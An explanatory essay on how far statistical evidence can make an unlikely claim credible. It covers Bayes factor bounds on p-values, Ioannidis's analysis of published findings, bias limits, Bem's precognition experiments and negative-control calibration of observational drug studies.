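The limit comes from comparing how p-values are distributed with and without an effect. They are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if there is no effect, whereas an effect makes small values more common. Sellke and colleagues describe the distribution under an effect with the curve ξ*p*<sup>ξ−1</sup>, where ξ lies between 0 and 1. When ξ is 1 the spread is even, and the smaller ξ is, the more the p-values cluster near zero. They then choose the ξ that makes the observed p-value as probable as possible, which is −1/ln *p*. Putting this into the curve gives the formula. Any other ξ would give a smaller Bayes factor in favour of the effect.

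To show why a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, Sellke and colleagues imagine a long series of tests of experimental drugs, half of them useless. Among the drugs with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% are useless, and typically about half are. A useless drug has a 1% chance of getting a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, and an effective drug's chance isn't much higher. It is also about 1% if the drug's true effect is half a standard error, and it peaks at 3.7% for an effect of two standard errors. For an effect of four standard errors, the chance falls to about 0.5% because the p-value is nearly always far smaller, so a p-value of 0.05 from a study that powerful is evidence against the effect.

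The figure of 2.5 depends on the assumed pattern of p-values. If the analyst can pick the single size of effect that best fits the data, in either direction, the limit is 3.4 at *p* = 0.05 and 113 at *p* = 0.001, and the larger limit could raise the doubter's probability to 10%. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) averages over possible patterns instead of choosing the most favourable, and gets 2.05 at *p* = 0.05. It also cites a limit of 7.55 from a different family of curves, which would still raise the doubter's probability to only 0.75%. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) notes that one-sided tests can exceed the original limit, though usually not by much.

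A more serious problem is that the limit ignores sample size. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) objects that the limit at a given p-value is the same for 50 people as for 50,000, whereas a real Bayes factor changes with sample size. The limit also treats "no effect" as exactly zero. Sellke and colleagues defend this as an approximation to "a negligible effect", provided that the effects people would call negligible are smaller than about a quarter of a standard error. In a huge study the standard error is tiny, so that condition fails and the analyst needs a different calculation.

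### What share of significant findings are true?

The same reasoning applies to a whole field of research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out what share of significant findings are true from three numbers. They are the significance threshold α, the power of the studies (the probability that a study detects a true effect), and *R*, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test:

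share of significant findings that are true = (power × *R*) / (power × *R* + α)

Suppose one in 1,000 hypotheses is true, and researchers test 100,000 of them with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05. They would detect 80 of the 100 true effects and get 4,995 false positives from the 99,900 false hypotheses, so only 1.6% of their significant findings would be true. With 20% power, the share would be 0.4%.

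The 1.6% is several times the 0.25% in the table, although the prior is the same. Pauker (2005) pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that the formula is Bayes' rule with a Bayes factor of power divided by α, which is 16 here. That factor is right if you know only that the result was significant. But many significant results have p-values far below 0.05, and those supply most of the evidence. In a study with 80% power, a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a Bayes factor of only 2.4. Sellke and colleagues call it "an egregious mistake" to report *p* = 0.049 as *p* < 0.05.

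Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique that shares the title *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected to the threshold for the opposite reason. They argued that it gives a study with a p-value of 0.001 no more credit than one that barely reached 0.05. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formula works with any threshold. But setting α to the observed p-value would overstate the evidence, since "0.001 or less" again includes much smaller values.

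Goodman and Greenland's main complaint was about bias. A second version of Ioannidis's formula assumes that bias turns some share of negative results into reported findings. In his example of a large exploratory study in epidemiology, with 80% power, one true hypothesis for every ten false ones and a bias of 30%, about 20% of significant findings are true. Without the bias, the figure is 62%. Goodman and Greenland also point out that, in the paper's examples, findings have a more than 50% chance of being true only in the kinds of study that started with a prior of at least 50%, so they call the proof partly circular. Ioannidis answered that most non-randomised research would probably fall below 50% even without bias, and that the rates at which later studies had refuted published findings matched the version with bias.

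Other critics objected to dividing hypotheses into true and false, since real effects come in all sizes. Neves, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated effects of varying size and counted those above a minimum as true. For the exploratory epidemiology example, 17 to 20% of findings were true, depending on how the sizes varied. Dividing hypotheses into true and false therefore makes little difference, though Neves and colleagues kept Ioannidis's assumptions about bias and the share of true hypotheses.

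Replication can make an implausible claim much more probable. If two independent studies with 80% power are both significant, their Bayes factors multiply to 256, which raises the probability of a claim from 0.1% to 20%. A third significant result raises it to 80%. However, the calculation must also include any nonsignificant results. *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to Ioannidis about replication, considers ten independent studies of one question. If a reader knows only that at least one was significant, the Bayes factor is about 2.5. If the reader knows only that at least three were, it is about 87, which raises a probability of 0.1% to 8%.

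### Frogs in inkblots

In *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* (1968), David Lykken, who later analysed the Minnesota questionnaires with Meehl, examined how people respond to a significant result they find hard to believe. Four years earlier, a psychologist named Sapolsky had proposed that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe that women conceive through the mouth and give birth through the anus. Patients with this belief would overeat if they wanted a baby and starve themselves if they didn't. They would also tend to see frogs in Rorschach inkblots, because a frog has a single opening, the cloaca, for waste and reproduction.

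Sapolsky compared 31 patients who had seen frogs with 31 who had not. According to their hospital charts, 19 of the frog-seers had eating disorders, compared with five of the others. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

Lykken described the theory to 20 colleagues, most of them clinicians, and asked how likely it was to be true. The median answer was 1%. He then told them about Sapolsky's results and asked again. The median stayed at 1%, and the highest answer rose from 13% to 14%.

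If chance were the only other explanation, the doubters should have become much more confident in the theory. A p-value of 0.0003 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 150, enough to take someone from 1% to 60%. Staying at 1% implies a Bayes factor of about one, meaning that they thought the result about as likely if the theory was false. Lykken gathered from their comments that they readily accepted a link between seeing frogs and eating problems, but not Sapolsky's explanation for it. Squeamish people might both see frogs and eat badly, for example, or a frog's big mouth might appeal to people preoccupied with eating. Few patients know what a cloaca is, and those who do probably also know that frogs' eggs are fertilised and hatch outside the body.

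Twenty colleagues of one sceptic are a small and unrepresentative sample, and people who have just given a number may not like to change it. But Lykken only partly sided with them. He argued that if readers could ignore any result that seemed too improbable, research on extrasensory perception could never become respectable, whatever it found. And if they could ignore any result they could explain another way, a result's importance would depend on how inventive they were.

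Lykken's own answer was that the prediction had been too easy to confirm. Like Meehl, he expected even unrelated psychological variables to correlate, typically at about 0.2. If they do, a false theory that predicts only the direction of a correlation has roughly a one in four chance of a significant success with 100 people. Such a success therefore has a Bayes factor of at most about four in favor of the theory, which would raise a doubter's belief in it from 1% to about 4%.

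Sapolsky's association was 0.46, much stronger than 0.2, but Lykken argued that this could count against the theory. He generously assumed that half of the frog-seers held the belief and that half of those believers had eating disorders. If the frog-seers without the belief had the control group's rate of 16%, then 33% of all frog-seers should have had eating disorders. In fact 61% did, significantly more than the theory could account for. Lykken's two assumptions are guesses, but no one could derive a number from Sapolsky's theory without some such guesses.

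Lykken recommended deriving several separate predictions from a theory. If a false theory has an even chance of passing each one, seven independent successes give a Bayes factor of up to 128. A factor of 128 would raise a doubter's probability for the theory from 1% to more than 50%. Lykken admitted that such predictions are seldom fully independent.

### Beautiful parents and their daughters

A doubter may also accept that an effect exists but find its reported size implausible. In a survey of 2,972 Americans, Kanazawa reported an 8-percentage-point excess of daughters among the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015.

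To turn this into a probability, some analysts use a flat prior, which treats every size of effect as equally likely. A flat prior is less cautious than it seems, because it assumes that an effect of 20 points is as likely as one of half a point. With this prior, the probability that the true effect is in the observed direction is one minus half the p-value, or more than 99% here.

Gelman notes that Kanazawa could have made about 20 comparisons, and that an analysis that avoids picking the best one gives a p-value nearer 0.2. Even with a p-value that high, a flat prior gives a 90% probability that beautiful parents have more daughters. Gelman would not bet on this at nine-to-one odds, since chance alone would produce a result at least that strong a fifth of the time. Earlier research had found that ethnicity, the mother's age and season of birth change the chance of a girl by less than half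 a percentage point. A prior that reflects this lowers the probability to around 60%.

The same adjustment shrinks the estimate. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best estimate then becomes:

8 × 0.5² / (0.5² + 3.3²) = 0.18 points

The probability that the effect is positive is 64%, even with Kanazawa's original p-value. Adding prior information weakens the conclusion because the flat prior put nearly all its weight on effects that nobody has ever seen.

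One reader who disagreed with the reasoning in Gelman's post argued that 90% is correct for someone who knows only the survey, and that the mistake is to ignore everything else. Another thought that using a prior to decide how much weight a study deserves is a form of confirmation bias, and wanted to compare rival effect sizes directly. That comparison also gives the survey little weight. The 8-point difference is only 1.4 times as probable if the true effect is half a point as if there is no effect. A p-value of 0.015 allows a Bayes factor of up to 5.8, but only for effects far larger than anyone had reason to expect.

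A noisy study of a small effect has a further problem, which is that its significant results are bound to be exaggerated. With a standard error of 3.3 points, an estimate must be at least 6.5 points from zero to be significant. If the true effect is below one point, every significant estimate is therefore more than six times too large. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, calculated what would happen if researchers repeated Kanazawa's study many times and looked only at the significant results:

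| True effect | Significant results in the wrong direction | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 46% | 77 times |
| 0.3 points | about 40% | 25 times |
| 1 point | 19% | 8 times |

A significant result from a study with 80% power exaggerates the effect by only 12% on average, and almost never gets its direction wrong. To have that much power for an effect of 0.3 percentage points, a researcher would need roughly 440,000 attractive parents and 440,000 other parents.

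Gelman also tested the claim on the children of *People* magazine's "50 most beautiful people". In the 1995 and 1996 lists combined, 56.6% of the children were girls, an almost significant excess. Adding the lists through 2000 reduced the figure to 47.7%, slightly below the usual 48.5%.

Kanazawa later reported the same pattern in Britain. According to *Beautiful British parents have more daughters*, children whose teachers rated them attractive at age seven had 23% higher odds of having a daughter 40 years later. A second sample provides stronger evidence than another analysis of the first, but 23% higher odds is a difference of about 5 percentage points. That is also much larger than the known influences on the sex of babies, so the doubt about size applies to both studies.

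### Working backwards from the doubt

All these calculations need a prior, and Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected to Ioannidis that nobody can know such probabilities. Reverse-Bayes analysis partly avoids this problem by starting with the result and working out what someone must have believed beforehand to stay unconvinced. Readers can then decide whether that belief is reasonable, which is often easier than agreeing on a prior. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Leonhard Held, Robert Matthews and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach.

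One version works backwards to the prior probability of an effect. Dividing the odds that someone wants to reach by the largest possible Bayes factor gives the odds at which they must start:

| p-value | The claim stays below 50% if the prior was below | The claim can reach 95% only if the prior was at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 70% |
| 0.001 | 1.8% | 26% |

Held applied this reasoning to the common misreading of a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that there is no effect. Under the Sellke limit, that reading can be right only for people who were already at least 89% sure the effect was real.

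Matthews's version, which he proposed for clinical trials in 2001, works backwards to the size of effect that the doubter considers possible. Suppose the doubter's prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and the study's 95% confidence interval runs from *L* to *U*, both above zero. After combining the two, the doubter remains unconvinced if the new 95% interval still includes zero. This happens whenever 95% of the prior lay within this distance of zero:

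(*U* − *L*)² / (4 × √(*U* × *L*))

Kanazawa's interval runs from about 1.5 to 14.5 points. Anyone who was 95% sure beforehand that beauty changes the chance of a daughter by less than about 9 points can therefore stay unconvinced. This doubt is easy to justify, because even extreme poverty and famine change that chance by only about 3 points.

Doubting the Danish study of frozen embryos and childhood cancer takes more justification. The formula uses logarithms for ratios, and the study's interval of 1.44 to 4.11 gives limits of 0.68 and 1.47. A doubter must therefore have already been 95% sure that freezing embryos raises the cancer rate by no more than 47% and lowers it by no more than 32%. That is a reasonable position, but someone who holds it should be able to point to evidence, such as the size of other risks from fertility treatment. The calculation uses the interval as published, so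 it doesn't account for the study's 90 comparisons or for any bias in the estimate.

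## Why can more data fail to make an unlikely claim credible?

The calculations so far assumed that a significant result comes from either the claimed effect or chance. It can also come from a flaw in the study. More data can make chance an arbitrarily unlikely explanation, but they do much less to rule out a flaw.

In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from a laboratory near Geneva were arriving about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would. They had timed some 15,000 neutrinos, and the result was six standard errors from what relativity allows. The long pulses of the beam might have blurred the timing, so the team repeated the measurement with very short pulses and got the same answer. A few months later they found that the timing signals in both runs had passed through a loose fibre-optic cable. Greenland and Rafi cite the episode as an example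 of a failed assumption about equipment.

### The limit that bias sets

Suppose a claim is false, but there is a probability *b* that the study has a flaw able to produce the result anyway. The flaw might be a confounder, a faulty instrument, a leading questionnaire or fraud. If there is no flaw, chance can still produce a result this extreme, with probability *p*. Therefore:

probability of the result if the claim is false = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *p*

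If the claim is true, the probability of the result is at most 1. The Bayes factor is then at most:

1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *p*)

As *p* shrinks towards zero, this approaches 1/*b*, which gives the limit:

odds after the data ≤ odds before the data / *b*

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the analysis testing it has a 10% chance of being flawed. A p-value of 0.05 can raise the claim's probability to at most 0.7%, a p-value of 0.001 to 0.98%, and a p-value of one in a billion to 0.99%. If a flaw were impossible, a p-value of one in a billion would put the odds at a million to one in favour of the claim.

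The extra data raise the probability that the study is flawed from 10% to about 99%, because a flaw is by far the most likely cause of a result that chance can't explain.

Ioannidis gives the same limit in a reply to critics and concludes that a finding cannot become more likely true than false until the bias is smaller than the prior odds. For a claim that starts at 1 in 1,000, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 0.1%.

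### Separate flaws and shared ones

A second study helps if its flaws are independent of the first study's. When each has a 10% chance of a flaw, the chance that both do is 1%, so the largest possible Bayes factor rises from 10 to 100. A third independent study raises it to 1,000. For a claim that starts at 1 in 1,000, the highest possible probabilities are:

| Chance of a flaw in each study | One study | Two independent studies | Three independent studies |
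|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 91% | 99.9% |

If the studies share the flaw, the second and third add no evidence. Whenever the first is wrong, the others are wrong too, so the limit stays at 1% no matter how many studies are done. The false causes in Ramos's proof replicate because every study leaves out the same confounder.

In most sets of studies, some possible flaws are shared and others are independent. Suppose each study still has a 10% chance of a flaw, but two of those ten percentage points come from a flaw that would affect every study, such as a fault in a questionnaire they all use. Three studies then give a Bayes factor of at most 49 instead of 1,000, and the claim's probability rises to 5% instead of 50%. Further studies of the same kind can never take the factor above 50. One study with a different questionnaire could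 add more support for the claim than a hundred more with the old one.

Agreement among test results can even lower the probability of a claim. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain that may have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and the test for it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from potters who added the element themselves. These pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

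If every test is positive, the probability that the pot is British rises from 50% to 95% after five tests, then falls to 62% after 20. An ordinary British pot should sometimes test negative, and would test positive 20 times in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts. A pot with the added element would do so about once in eight attempts, so 20 straight positives suggest that the test is not measuring origin.

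Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police identity parades. In the experiments they draw on, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If one parade in 100 is so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not, and the suspect's probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that probability to 95%. They see some wisdom in the ancient Jewish rule that a court could not sentence a defendant to death by a unanimous vote.

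The probability falls only if the evidence is noisy. If a true claim would produce a positive result nearly every time, one would expect a perfect record, and the probability levels off instead.

### What the limit assumes

The formula assumes that the flaw, if present, always produces the result. If it would do so only half the time, perhaps because it could push the estimate in either direction, the relevant probability is half of *b*, and the largest Bayes factor doubles to 20.

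It also assumes that the flaw could produce a result as large as the one observed. A very large effect can therefore convince a doubter when a very large sample can't, because fewer flaws could produce it. A result that matches a precise prediction, such as Einstein's prediction of how much the sun bends starlight, can also convince a doubter, because a flaw would rarely produce exactly the predicted number.

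Finally, the formula assumes that a flawed study carries no information. Gunn and colleagues consider what happens if the test still works on the doctored pots, but less well. With repeated testing, the probability that the pot is British first falls towards 50%, as before, but then rises again towards 100%, because even a poor test identifies the pot's origin if repeated often enough. Repeating most observational studies doesn't help in this way, because repetition doesn't reveal an unmeasured confounder.

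The strongest critics of this kind of calculation accept its algebra. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, derive a slightly more general limit for studies that may miss a real effect:

largest Bayes factor = (1 − power) + power / *b*

In Ioannidis's model, a 10% chance of bias cuts the Bayes factor of a good randomised trial, with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, from 16 to 5.7. At that power and level of bias, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 8.2, however strict the significance threshold. Critics object that a model with such a bias term makes it impossible for any study to surprise or convince anyone.

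Goodman and Greenland also argue that Ioannidis defined bias too broadly. In their example, a trial finds that a heart drug has no significant effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but clearly improves heart function (p = 0.001). The investigators might emphasise heart function, leave out the deaths, or manipulate the data until the drug seems to save lives. Only the manipulation creates false evidence about deaths. The evidence about heart function is sound in all three cases, so selective emphasis should not count against that claim. They add that when a claim comes from a search through thousands of candidates, its low prior already reflects the search, so a bias penalty for the search would count it twice.

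These are good reasons to define *b* narrowly, as the probability of a flaw that could produce this result for this claim, but they don't remove the limit. Ioannidis replied that researchers should understand and minimise bias instead of ignoring it. The disagreement is about how common such flaws are.

### Putting a prior on the bias

Many flaws vary in severity. A questionnaire can be slightly or badly misleading, and a confounder can be weak or strong. In *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland proposes giving the size of the bias its own prior, just as a Bayesian gives one to the size of the effect.

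In the simplest case, a study estimates an effect of 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point. The analyst thinks that the bias is as likely to be positive as negative and describes it with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 3 points. The total uncertainty is then:

√(1² + 3²) = 3.2 points

An estimate that is 5 standard errors from zero is only 1.6 times the total uncertainty. With 100 times as many people, the standard error falls to 0.1 points, but the total uncertainty falls only to 3.0 points, so the estimate is still less than 1.7 times the total uncertainty.

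Greenland's example is a study of sudden infant death. Of 775 mothers whose babies had died, 173 recalled taking antibiotics in pregnancy, compared with 134 of 797 other mothers. The odds of recalling antibiotic use were 1.42 times as high among the bereaved mothers, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.83. But these figures rely on memory, and bereaved mothers may try harder to remember, or recall drugs they never took.

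The conventional analysis assumes that every mother remembered correctly, which Greenland calls "an extreme prior which no one holds". He instead used earlier research to set plausible ranges for the errors. For example, he took it as 95% probable that between 5% and 20% of the mothers in the comparison group who reported no antibiotics had taken some. The estimate dropped to 1.19, with an interval from 0.37 to 3.42. Before seeing any data, Greenland had considered anything from 0.25 to 4 plausible, so he learned very little from the study.

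Chance contributed only about 6% of the remaining variance, so an infinitely large study with the same questionnaire would have narrowed the interval by roughly 3%. A small amount of a different kind of data narrowed it far more. Researchers had checked the medical records of 428 of the mothers, and when Greenland used these to correct the rest of the data, the interval shrank to between 0.79 and 1.87. That calculation treats the records as correct, although they show only what doctors prescribed, not what the mothers took.

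The answer depends on the analyst's guesses. When Greenland widened one of the priors, the interval grew to between 0.20 and 6.1. He thinks this sensitivity accurately reflects what the data can show. The conventional interval looks more objective only because it doesn't state its own guess, that the bias is exactly zero. The method extends to unmeasured confounders and to people who decline to take part, but each needs its own priors, and a biased analyst could choose them to support or undermine almost any result.

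### Mrs Stewart's cards

In *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter in a textbook on probability, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) used the limit to explain why strong evidence for telepathy fails to convince most scientists. His example was a set of experiments that S. G. Soal and Frederick Bateman described in 1954. A woman named Gloria Stewart made 37,100 guesses at cards, each with a one in five chance of being right. She made 9,410 correct guesses, while luck alone should have given her about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77.

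That is 25.8 standard deviations above what luck would give. If telepathy and luck are the only possible explanations, anyone whose prior for telepathy is not extremely small should now give it a probability that begins with more than 100 nines after the decimal point. But in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, the chapter's section on these experiments, Jaynes concludes that "this kind of experiment can never convince me" of her abilities.

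Jaynes points out that there are perhaps a hundred other explanations. Someone may have made mistakes in the records or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. She may have used a small mirror, or the researchers may have invented the results. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Each could produce 9,410 correct guesses about as easily as telepathy could. Luck almost could not, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves:

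odds of telepathy against deception = prior probability of telepathy / total prior probability of deception

Jaynes put the prior for telepathy at about one in ten billion. If all the forms of deception together had a prior of one in 1,000, the probability of telepathy after the experiment would be about one in ten million. That is a 1,000-fold increase, but deception would have gone from unlikely to almost certain. A higher score would have made luck even less likely without favoring telepathy over deception, so anyone who starts out thinking deception more probable than telepathy will end up believing in deception. Jaynes notes that later investigators of Soal's experiments found further evidence of deception.

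The calculation treats each guess as independent, which Jaynes admits is naive. After a few hundred guesses with too many successes, anyone would suspect a lasting cause and expect the high success rate to continue. Accounting for this changes the numbers but strengthens the argument, because the remaining guesses then add little evidence for any particular cause.

The same reasoning can lead sensible people to reject a true claim. Jaynes and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a method for analysing magnetic resonance signals that improved on the standard one by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought people would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement. But many readers thought they were more likely to be charlatans than to be right. More results from the same two people would not have helped much. They gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try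 the method on their own data, and the method eventually won acceptance.

### Bem and the replications

Parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar powers, offers the best-documented test of these ideas. Most of its studies are experiments rather than observational research. Random assignment removes most confounding, so any false results must come mainly from other flaws, such as selective reporting, flexible analysis, leaks of information and fraud.

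In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading psychology journal, most of them testing whether people can sense events that have not happened yet. In the first, participants guessed which of two curtains hid a picture, and the computer chose the curtain only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right in 53.1% of 1,560 trials. *Understanding uncertainty* (McConway, 2012) describes the second experiment, in which 150 people each made 36 choices between two similar pictures. After each choice, the computer picked one picture at random as "correct" and flashed an unpleasant image if the person had chosen the other. Participants chose correctly 51.7% of the time (p = 0.009). Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

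The journal printed a critique by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues alongside the paper. They argued that Bem had explored the data for patterns and then tested those patterns on the same data. They also calculated Bayes factors for ten of the tests. One gave substantial evidence for Bem's claims, three gave substantial evidence against them, and six gave little evidence either way. Bem and two statisticians replied that the critics had assumed unrealistically large effects. They proposed a prior with a 90% chance that any effect was below half a standard deviation, which made the evidence for Bem's claims look much stronger.

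That argument was about how well the data distinguished precognition from chance. Neither side's Bayes factors allowed for a possible flaw, and this omission mattered more as the data accumulated. In 2014 Bem and three colleagues combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and reported a Bayes factor of 7.4 billion in favour of precognition. Taken at face value, this would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to odds of more than seven million to one. But if there is even a 10% chance of a flaw shared by these experiments, or in the way Bem's team collected them, the probability stays below 1%.

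The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes this argument in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014). Bem's team had noted that Wagenmakers's prior odds were 10<sup>20</sup> to 1 against precognition, and that their evidence should reduce these to about 10<sup>11</sup> to 1. Alexander considers what would happen if two more sets of 90 experiments each reduced the odds by the same factor. Wagenmakers would then be almost certain that precognition is real. But whatever produced the first positive results, whether precognition or poor technique, will presumably go on producing them, and a reader who already expects another positive set learns little from it.

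Alexander also thinks that Wagenmakers's prior was far too extreme. Someone who held it would still blame luck after two perfect studies, each with odds of a billion to one against luck, and few people are that sure of anything. A doubter can reach the same verdict on Bem's experiments with a much more moderate prior and an ordinary suspicion that something went wrong. This doubter could still change their mind if better studies removed the suspicion.

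The 90 experiments also had visible weaknesses. One of the "exact replications" of Bem's work dated from 2004, seven years before the original, and the total included Bem's own experiments. Alexander found only seven peer-reviewed exact replications. Three had clearly positive effects, two clearly negative, and two close to zero.

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to reduce the chance of a flaw directly. Their Transparent Psi Project repeated Bem's first experiment in several laboratories. A panel of 15 people who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it worked on the design until they agreed it was sound. The software ran on a central server and sent each guess straight to a public archive that recorded every later change. Outside auditors monitored the work, and the researchers specified the analysis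 in advance.

Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, compared with 53.07% in Bem's experiment. The plan required at least 37,836 guesses with erotic pictures, so the standard error was at most about 0.26 percentage points. The result was therefore well within the range expected from chance, and about 12 standard errors below Bem's figure.

Kekecs and colleagues calculated that their design had more than a 95% chance of detecting a true success rate of 51% or higher, but it was much less sensitive to smaller effects. If the true rate were 50.2%, the study would wrongly find strong support for no effect more than half the time. The study also doesn't show what went wrong in Bem's 2011 experiment. A success rate as high as his would occur by luck alone about once in 130 experiments of that size, so a modest amount of selection could have been enough to produce it.

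### A control group for science

In a drug trial, the placebo group shows how many patients would recover without the drug. Crossman (2009), in *Parapsychology*, suggests that parapsychology is a placebo group for science, because parapsychologists run experiments, use standard statistics and publish in journals, but study something that doesn't exist. Their positive results therefore show how often scientific methods find an effect when there is none. If other fields find effects no more often, their positive results are not good evidence either.

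Ioannidis had made a similar argument about medicine. He imagined a field in which no nutrient affects the risk of a certain tumour, yet researchers have linked each of 60 nutrients to a 20 to 40% higher risk. Those percentages would measure only the field's bias. If there were two such fields, the one with the more impressive findings would have the worse methods.

Alexander adds that the usual safeguards of large samples, replication, strict p-values and meta-analysis don't solve the problem, because they guard against mistaking noise for a signal but not against a signal produced by a flaw in the studies. Bem's 90 experiments met most of these standards and still supported precognition.

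Alexander's favourite example is a pair of researchers who disagreed about whether people can sense someone staring at them over a video link. Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in the effect, usually found it, and Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, did not. They ran an experiment together using the same laboratory, equipment and procedure, and took turns to greet the participants and do the staring. Only Schlitz's participants reacted to the stares. Alexander takes this as a sign that a researcher's beliefs can affect results in ways nobody understands. But when the pair tried again with colleagues in 2006, neither found an effect, so the earlier difference may have been luck.

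Readers of Crossman's essay objected that calling parapsychology a control group assumes its claims are false, which is what its experiments are supposed to test. One reader pointed out that scientists once dismissed Newton's gravity as magic because it acted at a distance. Crossman concedes that some phenomena once considered paranormal turned out to have ordinary physical causes, but thinks this unlikely for telepathy or precognition. The Transparent Psi Project makes it easier to defend the assumption that parapsychology's claims are false, at least for Bem's first experiment.

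A more damaging objection is that parapsychologists may not resemble other scientists. A cancer researcher who finds that one compound doesn't work can test another, whereas a parapsychologist who finds no psychic powers may have no field left. People who choose parapsychology are also more likely to believe in psychic powers beforehand. Both differences would make the field more biased than most. But its researchers also face unusually hostile critics, which has sometimes made them more careful. According to Kekecs and colleagues, a parapsychology journal was already using an early form of registered report in the 1970s, assessing a study's plan before the results were known. It is therefore hard to say whether parapsychology gives too high or too low an estimate of the bias in other fields.

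Repeating a card experiment that seems to show telepathy can eventually make luck an unbelievable explanation for the results. But repetition can't rule out the possibility that the experimenter's face gives away the cards. For that, the researcher has to design a different experiment. Observational researchers have even more explanations of this kind to rule out, because they can't assign exposures at random.

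## How often do observational studies find effects that do not exist?

Medical researchers can build a control group for their methods from pairs of drugs and illnesses that nobody believes are causally linked. This gives a closer comparison than parapsychologists, who may be too unlike other scientists to serve as their control group. If a standard method is sound, about 5% of these drug-illness pairs should be significant at the 0.05 level. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) applies this test to three designs that researchers often use to look for side effects.

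### Drugs that should have no effect

Schuemie and colleagues first repeated two published studies as closely as they could, using American health records. One had linked isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, to acute liver injury, and the other had linked sertraline, an antidepressant, to bleeding in the upper gut. The repeated studies gave results similar to those of the originals.

They then ran the same analyses on other drugs. A drug qualified as a negative control only if its official US label did not mention the illness, a reference book on drug-induced disease did not name the drug as a cause, and a search of the literature found no study showing that it was one. The results were:

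| Design | What it compares | Negative controls significant at 0.05 | Average false effect (1 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort (liver injury) | People taking the drug and similar patients taking other drugs | 17 of 34 (50%) | 0.95 |
| Case-control (bleeding) | Past drug use of people with and without the illness | 33 of 46 (72%) | 2.5 |
| Self-controlled (bleeding) | The same patients' time on and off the drug | 33 of 46 (72%) | 2.2 |

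Chance alone would have produced about two significant results in each row.

In the case-control design, all the significant errors made drugs look harmful. Some of these errors have an obvious cause. For example, sucralfate treats ulcers, so people with bleeding ulcers are especially likely to be taking it. But leaving out sucralfate and five similar drugs reduced the average false effect only from 2.5 to 2.1.

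The cohort design had almost no bias on average because some drugs looked harmful and others protective, but the bias for any single drug could be large. Judging by the spread of the estimates, even an infinitely large study of a drug with no effect could easily have given an odds ratio as low as 0.33 or as high as 2.7.

These percentages limit how strongly a significant result can support the claim that a drug is harmful. If 72% of harmless drugs produce a significant result, the Bayes factor in favour of harm is at most 1/0.72, or about 1.4. The share of published findings that are false is a different figure, because it also depends on how many of the drugs that researchers test are really harmful.

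### Recalibrating the p-value

Schuemie and colleagues used the same negative controls to correct the p-values. The method has four steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each negative control's estimate, so that no effect is zero, and a doubled risk is as far from zero as a halved one.
2. Fit a bell curve to the biases, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The fit allows for each estimate's own sampling error, so that noisy estimates don't make the biases look more varied than they are.
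3. For the drug of interest, with log estimate *y* and standard error *s*, calculate *z* = (*y* − μ) / √(τ² + *s*²).
4. Convert *z* to a p-value in the usual way.

The ordinary test is the special case in which μ and τ are both zero. A larger sample shrinks *s* but not τ. The same was true with Greenland's prior on the size of a bias, but here the prior comes from data.

In the isoniazid study, the odds ratio was 4.0, so *y* is 1.39, and *s* is about 0.20. The ordinary test puts this nearly 7 standard errors from zero. For the cohort design μ is −0.05 and τ is 0.54, so the calibrated value is:

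(1.39 + 0.05) / √(0.54² + 0.20²) = 2.5

The p-value for isoniazid is now 0.01, so it still stands out from the drugs that don't cause liver injury. Sertraline does not stand out, because its odds ratio of 2.2 in the case-control design was slightly below the average for drugs with no effect. Its p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.71. Sertraline may still cause bleeding, as labels for antidepressants of its type warn, but the study could not distinguish a real risk of this size from its own bias.

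To check the method, Schuemie and colleagues calibrated each negative control using all the others. The number of significant results fell to 2 of 34 for the cohort design, 5 of 46 for the case-control design and 3 of 46 for the self-controlled design.

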